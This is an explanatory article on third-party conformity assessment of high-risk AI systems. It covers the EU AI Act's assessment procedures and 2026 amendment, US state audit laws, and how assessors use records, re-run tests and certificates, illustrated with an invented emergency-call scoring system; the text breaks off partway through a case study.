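# Third-party conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems

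## What third-party conformity assessment is and why AI is hard to certify

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product, process, service or organisation meets stated requirements. In third-party assessment, a body independent of both the supplier and the users does the checking. Classification societies began reporting to insurers on the condition of ships in the eighteenth century. In the late nineteenth century, specialised institutions across Europe regularly inspected steam boilers because a burst boiler could kill people nearby. Outside bodies now also check lifts and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends conformity assessment to AI. A provider (the firm that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) must have a "high-risk" system assessed before putting it on the market, although for many such systems the provider may carry out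 the assessment itself.

### Who does the checking

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish the field's vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020), known to practitioners as ISO/IEC 17000. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The result can be negative, and EU law makes this explicit by using the word "whether" in its own definition, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Both definitions rely on requirements set in advance. An assessor checks whether a kettle meets those requirements, not whether it is safe in general, so a dangerous kettle can pass if the requirements are weak.

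In first-party assessment, or self-assessment, a kettle maker tests its own kettles and then issues a statement called a declaration. In second-party assessment, the tester has an interest as a user, like a hotel chain that tests a few kettles before ordering five thousand. In third-party assessment, a body with no stake on either side does the work, and the written statement that follows is called certification.

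ISO classes a consultant as first party when the consultant audits a firm on the firm's behalf and under its control. It gives regulators who implement product law as an example of second parties, because they represent the interests of users, so a government inspection may not be third-party in ISO's sense. ISO defines independence as freedom from another organisation's "control or authority", and a certifier can qualify as a third party even though the manufacturer hires and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private assessors hired in this way.

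### From a written requirement to a withdrawn product

An assessment is one step in a longer process that starts with a legislator, who writes a requirement in general terms, such as that a kettle must not injure the person using it. That requirement is too general to test, so a standards committee turns it into something a laboratory can measure, such as how hot the handle may get or how soon the heating element must cut out once the kettle has boiled dry. In the EU, a maker who follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal) gains a legal presumption that the product meets the matching requirement.

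For AI this link is mostly missing. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in providers of AI systems. The delay is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules, which now apply from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

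Once a requirement is testable, the assessor can select what to examine (a sample of kettles, a set of documents), determine its characteristics, review whether the evidence is adequate, reach a decision and issue a statement. Afterwards, the assessor repeats some of the checks to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance. In EU law, an assessor that a member state has designated for this work is called a notified body.

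An accreditation body checks whether an assessor is competent and impartial for a specific kind of task. Accreditation for testing kettles, for example, doesn't show that a laboratory can test language models. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, and these bodies evaluate one another.

The last link is a public authority with powers that the assessor lacks. A certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate, but a market surveillance authority can order the maker to correct the product, take it off the market or recall it from customers, even while the certificate is valid. The certificate is only evidence of conformity, and ISO notes in its definition that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own. Jacobs and colleagues also warn AI providers that the CE marking, by which a maker declares that a product meets EU rules,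 does not protect them from product liability.

### Four kinds of assessment body

ISO does not certify anything itself, and its web page *Conformity assessment* refers readers to outside certification bodies. It publishes the ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards, which sets separate requirements for each kind of assessor. Accreditation bodies use these requirements to judge whether an assessor is fit for the job.

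| Activity | What the body does | Example with a lift | Standard for the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a set procedure | Measures how far the car drops before the brake holds | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Examines an item and determines whether it meets requirements, partly by professional judgement | Examines the finished lift in its shaft | ISO/IEC 17020 |
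| Management-system certification | Audits how an organisation runs its work | Audits how the factory records and corrects faults | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Product certification | Evaluates a product, process or service and certifies it | Certifies a lift model after reviewing its design and test results | ISO/IEC 17065 |

The inspection standard has had a new edition since March 2026, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026).

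Management-system certification is easy to confuse with product certification. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shows that a firm has procedures for its AI work and follows them, but not that any particular model works. ISO's *Information technology* (2024), an early outline of a guide to AI certification schemes, records a disagreement in June 2024 over how much such certificates are worth. Some commenters thought that certifying both the AI system and the firm gives the best grounds for trust. Others wanted no reliance on management-system certificates at all, arguing that a firm sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment under a management system, so the result may fall short of what other people would accept.

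Assessors' skills are divided in a similar way. Jacobs and colleagues, who all work for Germany's national accreditation body, point out that accreditation under 17021-1 alone does not make a body competent to assess a technical system, and that inspection bodies are not competent to assess a quality management system. The European association of accreditation bodies prefers 17065 for the AI Act's own third-party procedure, which covers both the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation.

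### What counts as high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by two routes, one of which relies on existing product law. Under that route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside assessment of that product. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, so an AI safety component in one of them is not classed as high-risk, however much harm it could do. Jacobs and colleagues call for this gap to be corrected urgently.

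The other route, which applies to most essential services, is a list of uses in the Act's third annex. The list covers safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. An AI component that disconnects an overloaded power line before it catches fire would plausibly count, and the Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example. The list also includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, classify emergency calls, or set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and ambulances. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it has no material influence on decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Outside EU law, people use "high-risk" more loosely, for any system whose failure could seriously harm someone.

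### An invented emergency-call system

A hypothetical system of the kind on that list scores emergency calls by urgency. A supplier sells it to a regional dispatch centre that receives 10,000 calls a day. The system reads a transcript of each call and produces a score from 0 to 100. A human dispatcher sees the score and decides what to send, and in which order. The supplier built the system on another company's general language model and releases an updated version of the system every month. Under the AI Act, the supplier is the provider and the dispatch centre is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The exemption for systems without material influence would hardly apply, because the score is meant to influence the dispatcher.

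An assessor of this system needs requirements that she can measure. "Trustworthy" will not do. The drafters of ISO's 2024 outline accepted the consequence: if nobody can state a property as a specified requirement, conformity assessment of that property is impossible. Here are three requirements that an assessor could work with, all with invented thresholds:

1. Of the calls that a panel of emergency doctors later judges life-threatening, the system gives at least 99% a score of 80 or more.
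2. That percentage differs by no more than one point between callers who speak the local language fluently and callers who do not.
3. The score reaches the dispatcher within three seconds of the caller describing the emergency, on at least 99.9% of calls.

A system can meet all three requirements and still fail people every day. If the doctors would judge 500 of the 10,000 daily calls life-threatening, the first requirement permits five dangerously low scores a day, and the third permits ten late ones. Whoever writes the requirement, not the assessor, decides whether five is tolerable. The requirements also cover only the software. Whether a tired dispatcher notices that a cardiac arrest has a score of 30 depends on both the dispatcher and the software, so an assessor would have to test them together to find out.

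### Why AI strains the method

Product certification relies on units of the same design behaving alike. A laboratory tests a few kettles, and the results hold for the rest as long as the factory keeps building to the same design. A generative model may respond differently to the same input, because the software picks each output partly at random. Suppose the invented emergency-call system scores a certain cardiac-arrest call too low on 2% of runs. An assessor who plays that call once has a 98% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, she needs 149 runs of that call alone, since 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. The supplier could make the test repeatable by switching the randomness off. That would help only partly, because the next caller will describe the same emergency in slightly different words, and the score may change with the wording.

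There is also no list of right answers to check against. A committee can specify when a kettle must switch itself off, but it can't specify the correct urgency of every possible call, and experienced doctors will disagree about some of them. So the assessor compares the scores with a panel's judgements, and the panel's own mistakes limit how precisely she can measure anything. For many other properties, the assessment methods were not yet settled. ISO's 2024 outline listed 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy to verifiability, in a table whose columns for assessment methods and reference standards were empty. The outline has since become a formal draft, ISO/IEC 42007. Its public enquiry ran until 3 November 2026, according to *Information technology* (2026), the draft's entry at DIN, the German standards institute.

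AI systems also change after they are sold. A certificate applies to the version the assessor examined, but the hypothetical emergency-call system goes through twelve versions a year. EU law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change large enough to put the old result in doubt, but this leaves open how large a monthly update has to be to qualify. The 2024 outline's chapter on patches and updates contains the note "Not sure how to tackle this." A system can also get worse without an update if the calls change, and it can get worse faster if it learns from its own effects. For example, if dispatchers come to follow the system's score and the supplier then trains the next version on their decisions, the system would learn from its own earlier mistakes.

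Jacobs and colleagues conclude that examining only the product is "inconclusive" when a system keeps learning or when nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They want assessors to examine the organisation behind the system as well, and to keep monitoring the system in operation. This approach seems right but has limits. Repeated inspection is already standard for lifts, but inspectors know what kinds of wear to look for, which is harder with a system whose behaviour is unpredictable. And the more an assessment relies on the supplier's procedures, the more it shares the weakness of management-system certificates, since good procedures can still produce a bad model.

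The other company's language model also makes it hard to define what the assessor is certifying. She could read every record the supplier holds and still know little about how that company trained its model. If the company alters the model, the emergency-call system changes even though the supplier has done nothing. BSI, the British standards body, lists a proposal for a separate standard on how to describe an AI system under assessment and define its boundaries, because ISO/IEC 42007 does not cover this. A certificate that covers only what the supplier built leaves out the language model, which does most of the processing. To include the model, the assessor needs the cooperation of a company that is not her client and may have no reason to give it.

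## Where the law requires an outside assessor and where it accepts self-assessment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the company whose language model it uses to agree in writing on information and technical access. It also adds fines for firms that ignore this duty. But the access is for the supplier, and the Act does not require an outside assessor to examine the invented emergency-call system.

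### What Article 43 requires

Article 43 of the Act determines who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on the market. The choice of assessor depends on why the system is classified as high-risk, not directly on how much harm it could do.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces in a crowd | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses internal control | 2 December 2027 |
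| Every other use on the Act's list, including emergency calls and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of a biometric system can choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can write where standards are missing. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Providers cannot yet make this choice, because the only harmonised standard that existed in October 2026 covers the provider's quality management, and the choice under Article 43 depends on standards for the system itself, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Unless such standards or common specifications are available by December 2027, every provider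 of a biometric system will need a notified body.

The notified body then follows Annex VII of the Act. It audits the provider's quality management system, including the plan for monitoring the product after sale. It also examines the technical documentation, with access to training and test data where needed. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must run tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model only after other means have proved insufficient. A certificate for a use on the list lasts at most four years. After issuing one, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

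Internal control, described in Annex VI, is much lighter. The provider verifies that its own quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI also has no equivalent of the periodic audits, so the provider has to assess its quality management system only once.

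Article 43 prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8 of the list of high-risk uses. Safety components in critical infrastructure fall under point 2, and systems that classify emergency calls fall under point 5. The supplier of the hypothetical emergency-call system would therefore itself recruit the panel of doctors, select the test calls, count the dangerous errors and sign the result. It could voluntarily hire a certifier, and a dispatch centre might insist on this in its contract, but the certificate would not replace any step the Act requires.

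At present no notified body could be designated for this job. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The list has codes for types of product, three kinds of biometric system, and the underlying technology, from rule-based expert systems to AI agents, but none for emergency calls, water or electricity.

An outside assessor could still be involved, for example where the list of high-risk uses overlaps with product law. Under the amended text, if a system has a use on the list and is also a regulated product, the provider follows the product law's procedure. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device, so if the invented system also advised the dispatcher on treatment, it might need a notified body. This gives the supplier, which defines the system's intended purpose, a reason to define it narrowly.

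Article 43(6) also lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other high-risk uses without a new act of Parliament, as the German electrical engineering association VDE explains. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The 2026 amendment left this power in place.

Authorities can also allow a system to be used before any assessment is complete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) lists this derogation, in Article 46, among the cases where a provider needs no prior assessment. The grounds include public security and the protection of life and health. In an urgent case, a civil protection authority may start using a system and request permission afterwards. This seems reasonable for a flood or an epidemic, but it means that essential services could get untested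 systems when errors would do the most harm.

### AI inside regulated products

For AI in a lift or a medical device, Article 43 relies on procedures that legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind. Most come from a 2008 EU decision that sets out eight "modules", lettered A to H. Under module A, the maker carries out the whole assessment. Under module B, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the maker then needs another module to cover production, such as module F, in which a notified body verifies the finished products. Under module H, a notified body approves the maker's whole quality system.

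Jacobs and colleagues went through the product laws that the AI Act relies on, listed every procedure, and marked in a table which ones the maker of each product category may use. They numbered the alternatives to show where the maker has a choice. As far as they knew, no one had made such an overview of the whole Act. Their analysis of legal texts shows which gaps are possible, but not how many makers use them.

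Jacobs and colleagues found that each of the eight modules applies to at least one product. The AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies closely resembles a variant called H1, in which a notified body approves the quality system and also examines the design. But they found H1 only in the product laws on lifts and cableways.

Many of the alternatives, such as modules B, C, F and G, involve no audit of the quality system. A maker of mass-produced gas boilers starts with module B and can then choose among four modules for production. Module D includes a review of quality assurance in production, while under module F a notified body checks the boilers themselves. If a boiler had an AI component that shuts off the gas when it detects a dangerous flame, a notified body using modules B and F could examine the component thoroughly without learning how the maker decides when to retrain the model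 or handles customers' reports of false readings. Nothing in the original AI Act would have filled that gap.

The table also shows which products escape the AI Act's high-risk class because product law requires no outside assessment of them. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could kill the patient. The Medical Devices Regulation puts such software in its highest risk class but requires no outside assessment, because the software is custom-made and not implanted. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems therefore don't apply to it.

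The law is less clear about AI in toys, certain machines and certain boats, whose makers can avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. On a strict reading, product law does not "require" outside assessment of these products, so the AI inside them would never be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading because Article 43 sets out when makers of high-risk products may avoid outside assessment this way, and that rule would have no purpose if doing so took the product out of the high-risk class. Their interpretation makes the class considerably larger.

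### What the 2026 amendment changed

Jacobs and colleagues were writing about the Commission's proposed amendment, which differs from the adopted text. The proposal would have added an assessment of the quality management system for AI in regulated products. It would also have deleted a sentence that applied Annex VII's document checks and possible tests to those products. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite weakness, because under module H a notified body could then approve the maker's organisation without assessing the AI system. They wanted assessments of both the quality management system and the AI system to be mandatory.

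The adopted Article 43(3) keeps the document checks and tests, and also requires an assessment of the quality management system and applies Annex VII's rules on periodic audits. In the boiler example, a notified body using modules B and F would now have to examine how the maker manages the AI and return later to check. This fixes the main defect that Jacobs and colleagues found in the procedures, at least for the products that Article 43(3) still covers.

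Machinery is no longer among them. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's first annex where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law already requires an outside assessment for machines with a safety function that keeps changing through machine learning. Jacobs and colleagues had singled out this provision as a partial remedy for the Act's classification rules. However, the Commission is instructed only to add requirements that machines must meet, not to change the assessment procedures. Those procedures include modules B and C, so the missing quality-system audit could persist there.

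Under the amendment, makers can still avoid an outside assessor if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The amendment states that putting a high-risk AI component in a product does not by itself oblige the maker to choose a notified body. This supports the interpretation of Jacobs and colleagues, since it implies that such products can be high-risk, but it also means that many products in the larger class may never have an outside assessor. The harmonised standards do not exist yet, so for now this option is theoretical, like the one for biometrics.

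Other changes narrow the high-risk class. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a product needs outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference, that requirement does not make its AI high-risk. The AI in a wireless heating controller might therefore fall outside the class, but it could still be high-risk if a fault could cause a fire or a gas leak.

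The preamble to the amendment gives three reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: late standards, late national authorities, and a delayed framework for conformity assessment in the member states. Because designated assessors are scarce, the amendment temporarily lets notified bodies that already work under product laws assess AI requirements too, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. It therefore mostly helps makers who want an early assessment.

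The amendment also changes who arranges some assessments. Usually the provider picks its own notified body. But if the same company or corporate group made both a biometric system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for the assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

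Many systems will not have been assessed in December 2027, even by their own providers, because the rules do not cover a system that was on the market before the date of application unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption applies to the type of system rather than the individual copy, so a provider that has sold one copy in time can keep selling the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the invented supplier sold its first copy to a public dispatch centre in November 2027, it could have until August 2030 to assess the system, provided that none of its monthly updates changed the design significantly. The supplier would be the first to judge whether an update was significant, and it would have an interest in deciding that it was not.

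### American laws audit developers

The American laws of 2026 cover AI developers and the auditors who check them, but none provides for certifying AI systems in essential services.

The Illinois law has the firmest audit duty. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it goes further than the California and New York laws on large AI developers by requiring an independent audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a tracking page for the bill, records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the duty applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law,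 with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, it must also hire a third party every year to conduct "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on frameworks (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

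The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists what the auditor must report. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed, the people who took part and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports, but the developer has to publish only a high-level summary. According to LegiScan's page, the law also exempts specified information from public-records requests. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge how thorough an audit was.

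If the invented emergency-call supplier did business in Chicago, this law would not apply to it, because it does not develop frontier models. The company behind the language model might be audited, but the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework for catastrophic risks. The company could pass even if the model regularly gave cardiac arrests a low score.

California came closer to certification in drafts of SB 813, though successive versions narrowed the idea (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In the early 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and to withdraw certificates from those that failed. If someone sued a developer with a certificate over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would have given developers a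 strong reason to seek certificates without making them compulsory, but it would also have given careless developers a reason to seek out lax certifiers.

By the summer of 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. The version described in the Assembly committee's analysis would have set up a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard, one for compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceed it. The commission was also removed before the final vote. The enacted law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must convene working groups on standards and procedures, and each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that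 the Assembly passed this version by 67 votes to 6.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 together with a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). As these sources describe them, the two laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited. The Assembly committee lists several earlier California bills that required independent audits in at least one version, including the bill that became the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, and notes that no such requirement had become law. AB 1018, which was still pending in July 2026, would have required audits of automated systems that make or help make "consequential decisions" about people. Of the American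 proposals covered here, it was the closest to an outside check on systems in use.

At federal level there is only a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released in June 2026. A federal centre would license independent verification organisations, and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. As the Assembly committee describes the draft, the verifier would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework and risk controls are adequate, since a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The verifier would also see unredacted records, and the centre could refer problems to the attorney general. The assessment would still cover the developer rather than individual systems in places such as a dispatch centre or a waterworks.

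### Britain, Singapore and China

Other governments have mostly avoided compulsory outside certification of AI. The UK government's September 2025 plan for an AI assurance industry is voluntary and starts with professional standards for assessors rather than certificates for systems. In 2022 Singapore released AI Verify, a toolkit for firms to test their own systems, and in 2025 it ran a pilot that paired firms using generative AI with outside testers. China requires a security assessment, under rules in force since August 2023, for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The provider may carry it out itself or hire an outside body, and much of the assessment concerns forbidden content. In all three countries, sector rules for products such as medical devices can still require an outside assessor.

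### The case for outside assessors and the case for penalties

The German Weizenbaum Institute's policy paper *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties. It says that self-assessment reduces administrative burdens but risks weaker oversight, less transparency and worse protection of fundamental rights.

The difference between products and services strengthens this case. An AI component in a lift may need assessment by a notified body, while an AI system that decides which heart attack patient gets the next ambulance does not, although its errors could kill more people. The people at risk also can't protect themselves by choosing a different system, because someone who phones for an ambulance doesn't know which software the dispatch centre uses. If repeated checks matter most for systems that change, as Jacobs and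 colleagues argue, it is odd that internal control omits them for a system with twelve versions a year.

A provider may also fail to look for a fault, or may not regard it as one. The California Assembly committee cites American Airlines, which extended its booking program to other airlines. An audit later found that the program put the company's own flights at the top of search results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was why it built the system, so self-assessment would not have exposed it as a defect. The committee also cites a 2020 case in which Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces, which the company later confirmed. These cases support outside scrutiny in general more than certification, because Twitter's users were not hired assessors checking a list of requirements.

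Some developers also want compulsory outside testing, at least for the largest models. In a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares such models to aircraft. He argues that a qualified third party should test them for four kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorities should be able to block a release. His argument concerns catastrophes, and it would not cover an emergency-call system unless the system's supplier also trained a model of that size.

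The EU's legislators explained in the preamble to the AI Act that they were limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had limited experience outside product safety and the risks were different in nature. This is a fairly good argument about timing. A rule that requires a notified body stops sales until a competent one is available. If the EU had applied such a rule to every use on the list while standards and national authorities were late, providers would have faced a queue, and a dispatch centre might have kept an older and worse system for years. An assessor without proper methods might also have issued a certificate anyway, and dispatchers might then have trusted the system more than they should.

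In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association similarly objected that the supply of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". They said the field lacked audit standards, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. They considered it even more important that auditors be independent professionals who work to standards and face consequences for misconduct than that they be third parties. In a separate objection to SB 813, the Chamber argued that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field to judge the standards for each.

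These objections partly succeeded, since the final law dropped the commission. But they are a weaker argument for leaving things as they are. The letter lists what a good audit system needs, and a registry with standards for auditors supplies some of it. The associations also don't explain why a provider's own staff, who lack agreed methods too, would assess a system better. Self-assessment does have an advantage, because a provider knows its system far better than an outside assessor could. But nobody outside can tell whether the provider has used that knowledge honestly.

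Penalties are supposed to solve this, but they may be too weak for small suppliers. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the AI Act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendment extended this limit to somewhat larger firms. If the invented emergency-call supplier has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. If a proper test with a panel of doctors costs €300,000, the fine alone makes testing worthwhile only if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is above 50%. Lawsuits, lost contracts and conscience would lower that threshold. But 50% is a lot to expect, because a caller whose cardiac arrest got a score of 30 will rarely find out that software was involved.

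So the choice depends on how often authorities would detect a bad self-assessment and how often an outside assessor would catch what the provider missed, neither of which the laws can settle. Market surveillance authorities could raise the chance of detection without notified bodies, for instance by testing a few emergency-call systems each year without warning. An outside assessor often has limited access to the system, and her value depends on which faults that access lets her find.

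## What records, interviews and model access show

An assessor can learn a good deal before testing anything by reading the provider's records and questioning the people who wrote them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would read safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), release checklists, records of decisions, incident reports and logs of problems staff reported to management. They would also interview staff in several departments. A much smaller provider, such as the hypothetical emergency-call supplier, should have simpler versions of most of these records.

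### Reading the file and asking questions

The assessor of the invented system might begin with the risk file, which lists the ways the system could harm someone and what the supplier did about each. She looks for missing risks, such as callers who whisper because an intruder is in the house. She also follows some of the listed risks through the other documents. If background noise is listed, the design documents should show how the supplier dealt with it, and the test results should include noisy calls.

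Incident records show whether the supplier learns from use. If dispatchers complained fourteen times that strokes got low scores and the risk file stayed the same, the supplier's complaints procedure changes nothing. Interviews can reveal the same kind of gap. The assessor could ask several people separately who can stop a monthly release and when that person last did so. If the head of product names the safety manager, but the safety manager first hears of each release from customers, the signed release checklist is weak evidence. Brundage and colleagues want interviews used to compare how staff make decisions with what the policy prescribes.

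All this evidence comes from the provider, which weakens it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade records by who could have altered them unnoticed. An AI system's own account of what it did is the weakest, followed by logs that the provider controls. A record is stronger if an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint of it, because any later edit would then show. The strongest records come from protected hardware that also prevents the provider from fabricating them. Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote about AI agents that act with little supervision, but the scale suits any log. They argue that even full access to a model is insufficient if the provider could have changed what the assessor sees.

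A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the response. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. The fingerprints of those readings were correct but covered only part of each response. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the record's makers left out and why.

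In the invented system, the log of scored calls might omit calls on which the software crashed. The assessor can easily check this against the dispatch centre's telephone records. If the centre received 10,000 calls in a day and the supplier's log has 9,940, she asks about the other 60. The third requirement permits only ten late scores a day, so those 60 could turn a pass into a failure.

### Re-running a sample of the provider's tests

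The provider's own test results are usually the most informative part of the file, but also the part it has most reason to embellish. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors reproduce a sample of these results. For this to work, the provider must first give the auditors a complete list of its tests, including abandoned ones. The auditors then pick tests from this list at random, so that the provider can't prepare for them, and run them on the version that customers use.

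Suppose a supplier lists 400 test results and the assessor re-runs 30 chosen at random. If 40 of the 400 are false, she has a 96% chance of picking at least one. If only four are false, her chance is 27%. A small sample can expose habitual carelessness or dishonesty, but it will probably miss a single doctored result.

The system's scores can vary from run to run, so one changed score proves little, and the assessor compares rates instead. Suppose the supplier reports that 99.2% of 1,000 life-threatening test calls scored 80 or more. She re-runs 200 of them, having decided beforehand that five or more scores below 80 would contradict the report. If the supplier's figure is right, there is only about a 2% chance that she will see that many. If the true figure is 97%, which would fail the first requirement, the chance is roughly 70%. Re-running more calls would make the test more reliable.

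Re-running a supplier's tests shows whether it reported the results honestly, but not whether it chose good tests. For example, if the supplier of a call-handling system never tested it on calls from children, every re-run could match the report without showing how the system handles those calls. The assessor would have to notice the omission when reading the file and then supply such calls herself.

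### A certificate for the firm or for the system

The invented supplier might instead offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system. Such certificates are voluntary and typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The standard requires a firm to assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, to assess those effects too. An auditor would ask for the minutes of the last risk review and check that somebody had acted on them, but she could do all this without testing the system on any calls.

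A certificate therefore does not show whether any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Even a failed audit may reveal little about the system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI that controls physical machinery, points out that the same finding against a firm can reflect weaknesses in different parts of its technology. A finding of "inadequate monitoring" at the emergency-call supplier could mean that nobody reads the dispatchers' complaints, or that the software fails to record which version produced a score.

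An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the European standards committee confirmed this gap in December 2025 and was drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, to close it. According to the paper, the gap exists because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the European draft deals with risks to people outside it. For example, if a system that scores emergency calls gives a cardiac arrest too low a score, the risk to the organisation is that the dispatch centre sues or cancels its contract, and the risk to people outside it is that the caller dies. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for assessments of the effects on people, but it helps explain why the EU didn't just adopt the international standard.

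ISO/IEC (2025) published a companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. It supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with AI-specific rules on matters such as auditors' technical knowledge, conflicts of interest and audit length. These rules should make certificates more consistent. A body that certifies a particular AI system under ISO/IEC 17065 may use the firm's certificate to avoid duplicating work, but it still has to evaluate the system.

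### A facial-emotion system against the Fraunhofer catalogue

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, carried out such an evaluation from beginning to end. The system they evaluated came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records the visitor's face and the plot of a film changes with the visitor's emotions. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. This detailed questionnaire covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time.

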